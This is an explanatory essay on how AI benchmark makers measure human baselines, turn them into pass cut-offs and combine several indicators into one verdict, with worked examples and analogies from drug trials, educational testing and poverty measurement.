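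A professional would not score 100% on this measure, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that a system is 41% of the way to professional performance. If a second freelancer, exactly as good as the first on average, redid every project, evaluators would sometimes prefer the first freelancer's version, and the second would fail those projects. If evaluators judged 40% of the pairs equal and divided the rest evenly, the second freelancer would have an automation rate of 70%. The rate could be lower still if the original freelancers had offered samples of their best work. Anyone who wants a cut-off for "professional level" on this indicator should therefore measure what a second professional scores.

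The evaluators' reliability should also be rechecked as scores rise. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But when nearly all the work fails, evaluators can agree often by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time. The reported figure is therefore weak evidence of reliability on close comparisons, which are probably much more common now. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. In the original study, an evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average.

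The benchmark also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team. Even a system that matched a second professional would have shown only that it can complete projects alone from a written brief.

### How to measure people

Many benchmarks take their human scores from whoever was easy to recruit. Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, note that the human score for MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark, comes from six university students, so it is unclear how well that score represents students in general. They instead gave GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro-Vision questions from an international test of eighth-grade mathematics, which already had results from 56 human populations. This is an excellent solution where such a test exists, but most specialist skills have no such test, so the benchmark's makers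 have to find their own participants.

Benchmarks of similar tasks measure human performance very differently. *VISTA* (2026), which tests AI agents on games and visual puzzles, describes the human scores used in several such benchmarks. GameWorld used two graduate students in computer science, one who had never seen the games and one who had studied the rules and practised the controls. AI GameStore used 106 people from an online recruitment service, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. Baby Vision used 16 adults with university degrees. All of these scores count as "human performance", but a system that beats the median player who had two minutes with a game has shown much less than one that beats somebody who has practised.

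A baseline can depend as much on how researchers treat people who give up as on whom they recruit. For another set of games in *VISTA*, participants had at most 30 minutes per game, and the baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. If ten people try a level and four finish, the other six don't affect the baseline. This is reasonable for measuring how efficiently successful players play, but it would be misleading as a baseline for the typical participant, who in this example failed.

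People paid a flat fee may stop early, which lowers the human score and makes the AI system look better. Most of the Remote Labor Index avoids this problem because the professionals had done the work before the researchers approached them, and the researchers paid an average of $41 only for a copy of it. Benchmark makers who commission new work could pay a bonus for good results.

Whether people and the model need identical conditions depends on the claim. If the claim is that a system is better at a task under given limits, both should work under those limits, as in GameWorld, where people and agents had the same limit of 100 actions per task. If the claim is that a client could use the system instead of hiring a freelancer, the system and the freelancer should each have their usual time and tools, because the client cares about the result and the price.

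The Atari comparisons show that unequal conditions can distort a result in either direction. Researchers often stopped an agent's game after 30 minutes, while record holders had played for hours. In some games, the score keeps growing as long as the player survives. Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow under stricter rules than the original study and found that it beat no records with a five-minute limit per game, one with a 30-minute limit and three with no limit.

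The agents had more practice than the human player. The 2022 agent that beat the usual human score in every game needed 390 million frames of play, or about 1,800 hours at 60 frames a second, while the human player had two hours. This difference doesn't undermine the claim that the trained agent plays better than this person, but it does mean the agent can't be said to learn as quickly.

Readers can judge a comparison with a human baseline only if they know the conditions under which the baseline was measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, therefore covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had.

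### Best or average, and how many people

Suppose the experts' score of 80 on indicator A of the invented benchmark is the average of five people's scores of 66, 74, 80, 86 and 94. The cut-off is then 66, and System X passes with 73. If the makers had used the best expert's score instead, the cut-off would be 10 + 0.8 × 84 = 77.2, and X would fail.

The best human score also tends to rise with the number of people tested. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 people is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. Whether a model beats the best human in a study therefore depends partly on how many people were tested. The average score doesn't tend to rise as more people are tested, so it is usually the better baseline unless the claim is about the best people in the world.

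An average of five scores is still very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average of all such experts is

80 ± 2.78 × 10.8 / √5,

where 10.8 is the standard deviation of the five scores and 2.78 is the multiplier for a sample this small. The interval runs from about 67 to 93. Since the cut-off is 0.8 of the way from the floor to the experts' average, it could lie anywhere from about 55 to 77. X passes at most of these values and fails at the highest ones, even if its own score of 73 is exactly right.

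With 20 experts who had the same average and spread, the interval would shrink to between 75 and 85, and the cut-off would lie between 62 and 70. X would pass anywhere in that range. But 20 experts would be far too few for indicator B, which X must pass to pass the benchmark. X scored 61 there against a cut-off of 60, which is based on an experts' average of 70. If the true average were above 71.25, the cut-off would exceed 61 and X would fail. With the same spread of scores, narrowing the interval to 1.25 tasks on either side of 70 would take nearly 300 experts, and few benchmark makers can recruit that many.

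## Turning a baseline into a cut-off

After measuring their baselines, benchmark makers still have to decide how close to the reference a system must come. Requiring it to match the experts' average would often be too strict, because about half of the experts would fail. Benchmark makers can choose the cut-off using several methods from AI research, medicine and school testing, but these can give quite different results from the same baselines.

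### A fraction of the way from floor to reference

The makers of the invented benchmark used the formula

cut-off = floor + f × (reference − floor),

where f is a fraction that they chose, in this case 0.8. The result is an anchored cut-off, meaning one that a stated formula gives from measured baselines. The same formula, turned round, gives a system's anchored fraction:

(score − floor) / (reference − floor).

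The anchored fraction is 0 for the trivial program and 1 for the experts' average, and a system passes an indicator if its fraction is at least f.

| Indicator | Calculation | Cut-off | X's score | X's anchored fraction | Anchored fraction of a score of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 0.8 × 70 | 66 | 73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| B | 20 + 0.8 × 50 | 60 | 61 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| C | 5 + 0.8 × 60 | 53 | 44 | 0.65 | 1.08 |
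| D | 15 + 0.8 × 70 | 71 | 74 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| E | 25 + 0.8 × 50 | 65 | 67 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

With a uniform cut-off of 70%, X would pass only A and D and so fail the benchmark. The last column shows that this cut-off is much stricter on some indicators than on others. It is slightly more lenient than the anchored cut-off on D, equal to the experts' average on B, and above their average on C, so a typical expert would fail C.

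An anchored fraction of 0.8 can mean very different things, depending on the baselines. *ANO* (2026) also applies the Atari scale's formula to simulated robots, with another learning algorithm in place of the human player. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), 0 is the result of a trivial policy and 1 is the best result known to be attainable, and both are fixed when a task is built. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers set 0 at the performance of a model they wanted to match or exceed and 1 at that of a stronger target model. They replaced the target with stronger models during development, and they warn that combined scores are directly comparable only if the references are the same.

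Some benchmarks leave out the floor and divide the system's result by the expert's. *OR-License* (2026), which tests AI agents on planning and optimisation problems, does this. For returns on assets, it compares the final values, so if the expert gains 10% and the agent gains nothing, the agent scores 1/1.10, or 0.91. A plain ratio works well if a result of zero means no ability. Otherwise it gives weak systems too high a score. On indicator E, the trivial program would score 25/75, or 0.33, and a cut-off at 0.8 of the experts' average would be 60 instead of 65.

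The formula treats every task between the floor and the reference as equally informative. On indicator A, a system can pass while solving 14 fewer tasks than the average expert. If those 14 are the only tasks that need expertise, a system without any expertise could pass. Benchmark makers can check for this by looking at which tasks the systems near the cut-off fail.

Anchored fractions also become erratic when the two baselines are close. If the trivial program scores 60 and the experts 64, each extra task solved adds 0.25 to the fraction, and a system that scores 72 gets a fraction of 3. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune the settings of machine learning programs, limits each task's fraction to between −1 and 1 so that a few such tasks can't dominate the average. This limit doesn't help with a cut-off, because one lucky task could still turn a fail into a pass. An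 indicator with baselines this close needs tasks that better separate experts from trivial programs.

### A percentile of a human group

Benchmark makers can also give the tasks to a sample of people and set the cut-off at the score that a chosen percentage of them fall below. A cut-off at the 50th percentile, the median, requires a system to do at least as well as the middle person in the sample.

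The five experts on indicator A scored 66, 74, 80, 86 and 94, so their median is 80. System X scored 73, which gives it an anchored fraction of 0.90, but it beat only one expert. The fraction is high because X covered most of the distance from the trivial program's score to the experts' median. X still trails four of the five experts because their scores are close together compared with that distance.

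*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google, proposes ranking AI systems by human percentile on ten cognitive faculties, such as reasoning, attention and learning. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real-world settings, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Google considers using the best human score as the threshold instead, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

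Estimating the 99th percentile also requires a large sample. If researchers test 100 random people, there is a 37% chance that none of them scores above the group's true 99th percentile. They would need to test about 300 people to reduce that chance to 5%.

A percentile is easy to explain, but it is a useful cut-off only if the group's performance is a sensible standard for the task. A system at the group's median can't do a job safely if most of the group can't, but a system at the 10th percentile may be good enough if nearly all of the group can. A system's percentile also depends on which group it is compared with, as GPT-4's bar exam percentiles showed.

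Examiners have long used a similar rule that sets the pass mark one standard deviation below the group's average. For indicator A, that gives 80 − 10.8, or about 69. If scores follow a normal distribution, 84% of the group pass, however good or bad the group is. *Standard setting*, which compares this rule with expert judgement, describes its choice of one standard deviation as entirely arbitrary.

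### A margin below the reference

Medicine has a more cautious way of setting a cut-off below a reference. When an effective treatment for a serious illness already exists, giving patients a placebo would often be unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set margin. The US Food and Drug Administration explains how to derive this margin in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

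Researchers begin by estimating the existing drug's whole effect, which the FDA calls M1, from earlier trials that compared it with a placebo. To be cautious, they usually take the low end of the 95% confidence interval instead of the best estimate. A new drug that was worse than the existing one by M1 might be no better than a placebo, so clinicians choose a smaller margin, M2, the largest loss of effect they would accept.

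The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the existing drug, streptokinase, had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a low end of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1. On clinical grounds, a new drug was expected to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so M2 was 1.05. The trial therefore had to rule out a death rate more than 1.05 points higher with reteplase than with streptokinase. It ruled this out, and reteplase reached the market.

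In a benchmark, the trivial program takes the place of the placebo and the experts take the place of the existing drug. On indicator A, the experts average 80 tasks, and the low end of the interval around that average is about 67, which is 57 tasks above the floor. If the makers accept a loss of 20%, the margin is 0.2 × 57, or about 11 tasks, and the cut-off is 80 − 11 = 69. The anchored cut-off is lower, at 66, because it treats the experts' average as exact.

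X would not pass under the FDA's rule, which requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within the margin. X's score is 7 tasks below the experts' average, which is within the margin, but with only 100 tasks, its true shortfall could plausibly be as large as 16, even if the experts' average were exact.

The FDA says M2 can never exceed M1. Benchmark makers could easily break this rule by adopting a standard such as "within 10 points of human performance" for every indicator. If people score 48 on one indicator and a trivial program scores 40, the program passes on that indicator.

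The method also assumes that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones, which the FDA calls the constancy assumption. The drug may work less well if patients now receive other medicines. An old baseline has the same weakness if the tasks or tools have changed since. But benchmark makers can rerun a trivial program or an old model without harming anyone, whereas doctors often can't give patients a placebo.

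Careless work is a particular danger in non-inferiority trials because it can hide a real shortfall, whereas in an ordinary drug trial it tends to hide a real benefit. Suppose a system is 20 points behind the experts and the margin is 12. If half the tasks are broken so that nobody can solve them, the gap shrinks to about 10 points and the system passes. Setting the margin as a fraction of the gap between floor and reference would mostly avoid this error, because the margin would shrink too.

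### Contrasting groups

If evaluators already know which of some systems have the ability, they can look for the cut-off that sorts them best. School examiners call this the contrasting groups method. For each possible cut-off, they count the incompetent candidates who would pass and the competent ones who would fail, and then choose the cut-off with the lowest value of

harm of a wrong pass × number of wrong passes + harm of a wrong fail × number of wrong fails.

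Suppose the makers of the invented benchmark find ten systems that have successfully done the work that indicator A tests for real clients, and ten that have tried and failed. The successful systems score 55, 60, 66, 68, 72, 75, 79, 83, 88 and 92. The others score 22, 31, 38, 44, 49, 53, 57, 61, 64 and 70.

| Cut-off | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Harm if both are equally bad | Harm if a wrong pass is 3 times as bad | Harm if a wrong fail is 3 times as bad |
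|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 65 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 71 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The best cut-off is 65 if a wrong pass and a wrong fail are equally bad, 71 if a wrong pass is three times as bad as a wrong fail, and 55 if a wrong fail is three times as bad as a wrong pass. X scores 73, so it passes in all three cases.

In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie describe a version for larger groups. Examiners work out what share of the candidates at each score are competent, smooth out random variation in those shares, and find the score at which the share is high enough. As with the hospital's choice, the required share depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For example, if a wrong pass is twice as bad as a wrong fail, the required share is 67%.

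Zieky and Perie think this method has the strongest theoretical basis of those they describe, and it is the only one that lets examiners estimate how often each kind of mistake will happen. The estimate is only right, though, if the groups resemble the candidates who will take the test. The example has equal numbers of competent and incompetent systems. If only one in ten submitted systems is competent, a cut-off of 65 misclassifies about 11% of submissions and a cut-off of 71 about 4%, so 71 is better even if the two mistakes are equally bad.

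Small groups also give unreliable results. In an example from *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies*, one novice passed a test (9.1%) and no expert failed. Curves fitted to the scores suggested that in much larger groups 2.7% of novices would pass and 6.4% of experts would fail. Zieky and Perie suggest at least 100 people in each group. AI evaluators would struggle to find 100 clearly competent systems, and many would be variants of the same few models, so they would provide less information than 100 separate people.

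The evaluators also have to classify the systems without looking at their scores. If they use another benchmark to decide which systems are competent, they will mostly reproduce that benchmark's cut-off, along with any mistakes in it.

### Imagining a barely competent candidate

When examiners don't have such groups, they often ask experts to imagine a candidate who is only just good enough. In the most widely used procedure, the Angoff method, each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. If an expert gives five questions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the candidate's expected score is 3 out of 5. The cut-off is the average of the experts' expected scores.

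Many panels hold several rounds so that judges can compare their estimates and revise them. Cizek gives an example with 13 judges and ten questions. The judges' cut-offs ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, while the average rose only from 72.6% to 73.8%.

Closer agreement doesn't mean the estimates are more accurate. *Insights into the Angoff method* describes research in which discussion brought the judges' estimates closer to each other but not to candidates' real results. Further rounds can also move the cut-off. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* reports that a panel for the Korean medical licensing exam, which judged only whether the candidate would get each question right, lowered its cut-off from 67.8% to 61.9% over five rounds.

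In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025) checked whether two panels would set the same cut-off. They divided 12 dental specialists into two groups with similar experience and gave both the same training. On 20 multiple-choice questions, the first panel set a cut-off of 49% and the second set 66%, so a student with 12 correct answers (60%) would pass under the first panel and fail under the second. Yet the judges within each panel agreed well with each other. On ten short-answer questions, the cut-offs were much closer, at 52% and 57%.

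Two panels of six can't show how often this happens, and Ho and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which separate panels agreed closely. They suggest those panels may have agreed because the judges could see how difficult the questions had been for real candidates. But they also cite an experiment in which judges changed their estimates to fit such data even when the researchers had manipulated it. Panels may therefore agree partly because their judges copy the same figures.

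Cizek quotes a 1993 report in which Shepard and three co-authors called the Angoff method "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges may be unable to form a stable picture of a borderline candidate. Zieky and Perie are more lenient, and recommend comparing the cut-off with real test results and being ready to set it another way if the two don't agree.

Using an imagined candidate to set the cut-off causes a further difficulty for AI benchmarks. A judge who pictures a barely competent human expects that person to solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, but an AI system may reach the same total by solving several hard tasks and failing some easy ones that the job depends on.

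The bookmark method gives judges an easier task. Examiners order the questions by measured difficulty, and each judge places a bookmark before the first question that the borderline candidate would have less than a 67% chance of answering correctly. Measurement experts then use a model of difficulty and ability to convert the bookmark's position into a score.

### A common scale of difficulty and ability

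That model comes from item response theory, which places test takers and questions on the same scale. Fang and colleagues, who gave language models an international mathematics test, use this formula for multiple-choice questions:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−1.7 × a × (θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The parameter a measures how sharply the question separates stronger test takers from weaker ones, and c is the chance that a very weak test taker guesses the right answer. For an open-ended question, c is 0, so a test taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

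Benchmark makers can then set the cut-off as a value of θ, such as the average ability of a human group. Suppose they choose θ = 1 and use open-ended tasks with a = 1. A system at the cut-off would solve 85% of tasks of difficulty 0 and 50% of tasks of difficulty 1. The required ability is the same in both cases, so they can replace tasks that have leaked online without making the benchmark easier or harder to pass. This largely answers Glass's complaint about examiners who demand 80% whatever the questions are.

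The formula also shows how much the bookmark method depends on its 67% rule. If a judge places the bookmark at difficulty 0.6, the borderline candidate's ability is about 1.0 under that rule, but it would be 0.6 if "probably" meant a 50% chance. With the bookmark in the same place, the cut-off on tasks of difficulty 0 would fall from 85% to 73%.

Fang and colleagues' method, PATCH, uses question difficulties that the organisers of TIMSS 2011 had already estimated from students' answers. About 4,000 students took the test in each country or region. Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro-Vision the 88 published questions, repeated the test with 11 slightly different versions of the instructions, and combined the results into one ability estimate for each model.

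GPT-4 scored higher than the average student in every country, but how clearly depended on the scale. Its confidence interval for the percentage of correct answers was entirely above that of South Korea, the next best. On the ability scale, the intervals were wider and overlapped, because this scale also allows for differences between questions. If the cut-off had been the South Korean average, GPT-4's pass would have looked secure on the percentage scale but doubtful on the ability scale.

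The scale assumes that questions that are difficult for students are also difficult for language models. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this is debatable. More than a third of the questions include visual material, for example, so a model that reads diagrams badly could fail questions that most students find easy. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, citing evidence that humans and AI systems tend to fail on the same tasks if researchers measure difficulty well. Benchmark makers can test this on their own tasks by checking whether AI systems fail mostly on the ones people find hard.

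They could avoid the problem by estimating difficulty from AI models instead. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) does this with a fixed panel of models and keeps only the tasks that at least one of them passes between 20% and 80% of the time. A model much stronger than the whole panel would pass nearly all of these tasks, so the method generates harder ones when needed. Romero and colleagues object that a population of models is a volatile reference because AI is improving so quickly.

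They would rather use the whole world's population. On their scale, a task's level is −log(p), where p is the share of all people who could solve it. With base-10 logarithms, a task that one person in 100 could solve is at level 2, and one that one in 1,000 could solve is at level 3. Nobody has tested a sample of all humanity, so they use a language model to estimate p from the results and backgrounds of people who took a test. Its estimates were fairly accurate when it extrapolated from some of a test's participants to all of them. Extrapolating from schoolchildren to all living adults is a much larger step, and there are no results to check it against.

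### What the formulas leave open

On indicator A, the floor of 10 and the five experts' scores gave cut-offs of 66, 69 and 80, and the contrasting groups gave 55, 65 and 71. All six are calculated correctly, but each formula needs a number that the baselines don't supply: f, a percentile, a margin or the relative harm of two mistakes.

In comments on the 2010 draft of the FDA's guidance, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, called the choice of how much effect to preserve subjective and often poorly understood. It proposed requiring only M1, which would show that a new drug works better than a placebo. A benchmark that followed this proposal would pass any system that clearly beats a trivial program. This would avoid the subjective choice, but passing wouldn't support a claim that the system works at an expert's level. The EMA, the European Union's medicines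 regulator, keeps the choice and requires researchers to justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds. It says no rule can cover every clinical situation.

No trial showed that a new drug should keep half of streptokinase's benefit, but anyone can see that this choice allows up to about one additional death per 100 patients, and can argue that this is too many. The makers of the invented benchmark haven't explained what 0.8 allows. They could start by showing the people who will rely on the verdict the kinds of tasks that experts solve and a system at the cut-off doesn't, and asking them whether they could accept those failures.

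The makers could also work backwards from the contrasting-groups cut-offs of 55, 65 and 71, which correspond to f values of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.87. On indicator A, a value of 0.8 is reasonable if the two mistakes are equally bad and about half of the systems are competent, but too lenient if a wrong pass is three times as bad as a wrong fail. This would justify 0.8 only for A. On another indicator, the tasks that separate competent systems from incompetent ones might all lie in the last fifth of the distance to the experts, and the makers would need a higher f.

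## Combining several indicators into one verdict

Once each indicator has a cut-off, the makers of a benchmark must choose a rule for combining the results into one verdict. The invented benchmark requires at least four passes out of five. Its makers could instead have required all five, or averaged the anchored fractions without counting passes. System X's fractions are 0.90 on A, 0.82 on B, 0.65 on C, 0.84 on D and 0.84 on E, which average 0.81.

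| Verdict rule | Result for X | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all five | fail | X misses the cut-off on C |
| Pass at least four of five | pass | X passes A, B, D and E |
| Average fraction of at least 0.80 | pass | X averages 0.81 |
| Average of at least 0.80, with no fraction below 0.70 | fail | X has 0.65 on C |

X's scores are the same in every row, so the makers need a reason for their choice of rule. They should base that choice on the claim they want to make.

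Requiring a model to pass every test makes sense when lacking any one ability makes the others useless. A hospital can't use a system that writes clear discharge letters but gets the doses wrong. However, a missing ability only matters this much if nobody else can supply it. Attackers might do the one step a model can't, so it would be rash to call a model safe because it failed one of five attack tests. If a single ability is enough to cause harm, one pass should be enough to trigger safeguards. A developer who tests for help with biological weapons and for help with cyber attacks should apply safeguards if the model passes either test.

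Averaging the indicators suits cases where strengths can offset weaknesses. For example, a company that buys equal numbers of five kinds of project, and cares only how many turn out well, loses nothing if a system is poor at one kind and excellent at another. Requiring a system to pass four of five indicators is better when the indicators are imperfect tests of one broad ability, because a single failure may reflect a bad test.

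Averages can also hide a complete lack of ability on some indicators. Suppose a system gets perfect scores on A, B and E but does no better than the trivial program on C and D. Its fractions are 1.29, 1.60, 1.50, 0 and 0, so it passes with an average of 0.88. If the makers cap each fraction at 1, the average drops to 0.60 and the system fails. But a system that matches the experts on four indicators and the trivial program on the fifth still averages 0.80 and passes. To exclude it, the makers need a minimum for each indicator, like the one EverydayBench uses for the parts of a task. They then have to justify the minimum too, because X passes with a minimum of 0.65 and fails with anything higher.

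The choice of rule also determines which small changes in the scores affect the verdict. If X solved two fewer tasks on B, it would fail the four-of-five rule but still pass on its average. If it instead solved four fewer on C, its average would be too low. It would still pass the four-of-five rule, even if it solved nothing on C.

### How errors add up

A system that has an ability can still fail the indicator through bad luck, with a probability that depends on how uncertain its score is. Suppose a system has all five abilities and passes each indicator with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It passes all five with probability

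0.9⁵ = 0.59,

and at least four with probability

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.92.

If a benchmark requires a system to pass all five of its indicators, a competent system with an independent 90% chance on each fails 41% of the time. To pass all five 90% of the time, it would need a 98% chance on each. With ten indicators and a 90% chance on each, it would pass them all only 35% of the time.

The next table adds systems that lack some of the abilities, assuming that a system without an ability still passes the indicator for it by luck 10% of the time.

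| System | Passes all five | Passes at least four | Passes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has all five abilities | 59% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Lacks one | 7% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| Lacks all five | 0.001% | 0.05% | 41% |

The four-of-five rule looks excellent if every system has either all the abilities or none, but it has a 69% chance of passing a system that lacks one ability, because allowing one unlucky failure also allows one real gap. If that gap matters, the benchmark's makers would do better to keep the all-five rule and measure each indicator more precisely.

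Requiring only one pass has the opposite problem. A developer who adds safeguards after any pass would do so for 41% of models with none of the five dangerous abilities. With ten indicators, the figure would be 65%. This false-alarm rate may be acceptable if missing a danger is much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, but the developer should know the rate before choosing the rule.

### Correlated and duplicate indicators

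These figures assume that chance affects each indicator independently. In practice, the same agent software may run all the tasks and the same language model may grade them, so one fault can affect every score. Suppose a software fault makes a competent system fail every indicator in 5% of evaluations. In the other 95%, it passes each indicator independently, and its overall chance of passing each one is still 90%. Its chance of passing all five then rises from 59% to 72%, and its chance of passing at least four is 93%.

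If the errors always occur together, the system passes everything 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%, so both rules give 90%. Under the all-five rule, this helps both competent and incompetent systems. A system that lacks all five abilities, with a 10% chance of passing each indicator, would pass all five 10% of the time, compared with 0.001% if the errors were independent. Five passes are therefore much weaker evidence when a single lenient grader could have produced them all.

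Abilities, like errors, can be correlated. Google has proposed comparing AI systems with people on ten cognitive faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all ten. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 11 would. Scoring above the median on all ten is therefore much harder than being a typical person, and how much harder depends on the correlation.

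When two indicators measure almost the same thing, the benchmark counts one ability twice. Suppose the makers add an indicator F that is nearly a copy of C, and X again gets a fraction of 0.65. X now passes four of six indicators and its average falls to 0.78, so it would fail both on its average and under a rule that required five passes. If F were nearly a copy of A instead, X would pass five of six with an average of 0.83, so the verdict would depend on which ability the makers happened to test twice.

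Benchmark makers can test whether two indicators measure the same ability by checking whether the same systems pass and fail each one. This isn't conclusive, because newer models tend to be better at most things, which makes even unrelated abilities look connected. The makers should therefore compare the tasks themselves too. If the indicators do measure the same ability, the makers can merge them or give each half the weight.

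### Two cut-offs in the measurement of poverty

Economists have to combine indicators when they decide who is poor, since someone may have enough money but little schooling and bad health. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, set one cut-off for each dimension of life, such as income or schooling, and call a person deprived in any dimension where they fall below it. A second cut-off, k, is the number of deprivations that makes someone poor. If cᵢ is the number of dimensions in which person i is deprived, that person is poor when

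cᵢ ≥ k.

The method counts failures instead of passes, but the invented benchmark's four-of-five rule can be written either way. A system fails the rule if it fails at least two indicators, so k is 2.

Under the union approach (k = 1), a person with just one deprivation counts as poor. Alkire and Foster think this would be right if every deprivation were a terrible human rights abuse and the data were highly reliable. Reliability matters because a single measurement error could get somebody classified as poor. When there are many dimensions, the union approach also tends to classify most of the population as poor. The intersection approach, which requires deprivation in every dimension, misses people who are, for example, deprived in everything except health. The Florida school district's rule, which required children to fall below several cut-offs at once, had the same weakness.

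Alkire and Foster recommend an intermediate value of k, and accept that the choice can reflect values or policy. For example, a government that wants to focus on the poorest tenth of the population could pick the k that identifies about a tenth of people as poor. However k is chosen, they advise checking the results for nearby values, or even for all possible values.

A study of poverty measurement used 2004 survey data on 45,884 American adults, with income, self-reported health, health insurance and schooling as its four dimensions. Its measure multiplies the share of a group who are poor by the average share of dimensions in which those poor people are deprived.

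| Group | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.101 | 0.014 |
| African American | 0.193 | 0.122 | 0.049 | 0.006 |
| White | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The order of the groups is the same at every k, so the ranking does not depend on the choice of k. Every group's poverty figure, however, falls by a factor of more than 20 between k = 1 and k = 4. A person's status can also change, since someone with two deprivations is poor at k = 2 but not at k = 3.

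A benchmark's makers can easily check how the verdict changes with the number of indicators a system must pass. On a benchmark with five indicators, System X passes four, while System Y falls one task short on every indicator. X passes the benchmark if the rule requires one to four passes and fails if it requires five. Y fails under all of these rules, so X always does at least as well as Y. But if the makers lowered each cut-off by one task, Y would pass all five indicators and X would still pass only four. Changing only the number of required passes can't reveal this, so the makers also need to vary the rule and the cut-offs together.

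The best-known use of the method is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with researchers at Oxford. It has ten indicators in three dimensions, and each dimension has a third of the total weight. Health and education have two indicators each, so each indicator has a weight of 1/6 (UNDP, 2025). The six indicators of living standards have a weight of 1/18 each. A household is poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least 1/3, and severely poor if they reach 1/2. It is vulnerable to poverty if the total is between 1/5 and 1/3.

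Grouping the indicators limits double counting. If UNDP added a seventh indicator of living standards, the other six would lose weight and the dimension would still count for a third. But the weights make the rule harder to understand. A household deprived in five of the six living-standards indicators, which is half of all ten, scores 5/18, or 0.28, and isn't poor because the cutoff is 1/3, while a household deprived in just the two health indicators scores 1/3 and is poor. dpa-AFX's *Number Of People Living In Poverty Has Risen To 1.2 Bln* (2026) leaves out the weights when it describes a person as poor if deprived in at least a third of the indicators.

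The World Bank has a similar measure with six indicators, three equally weighted dimensions and the same threshold of 1/3. One dimension contains only monetary poverty, so a household in monetary poverty counts as poor however well it does on the other five indicators. Makers of a weighted benchmark can check whether failing a single indicator is enough to fail a system by listing the smallest sets of failures that would do so.

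Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analyses in Poverty Measurement*, tested the global index with ten other values of the second cut-off and 231 other sets of weights. They also tried leaving out each of the six living-standards indicators in turn. In their early results, comparisons between 1,226 regions changed little within plausible ranges, such as 20% to 50% for the second cut-off. The union approach was less stable, which makes sense because adding a single indicator can make a household count as poor, just as a system that has to pass every test can fail because of one added test.

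They also checked whether the same people remained poor, since the number of poor people can stay the same while different people are counted as poor. Similarly, two verdict rules might each pass 6 of 20 AI systems without passing the same six.

### A ten-part score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It divides these abilities into ten domains, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, and gives each 10% of the total score.

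| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

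These scores are out of date and can't be used to judge current models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website. But the dispute about how to add up the scores applies to any benchmark of this kind.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strong domains make up for a missing one. GPT-5 scored more than half of the total despite being unable to store anything in long-term memory. Fourati instead uses a family of averages,

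Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The ordinary average has p = 1. As p falls, weak domains matter more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores, and for very negative p it approaches the lowest score. For two scores of 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean is 30%, and the result for p = −1 is 18%.

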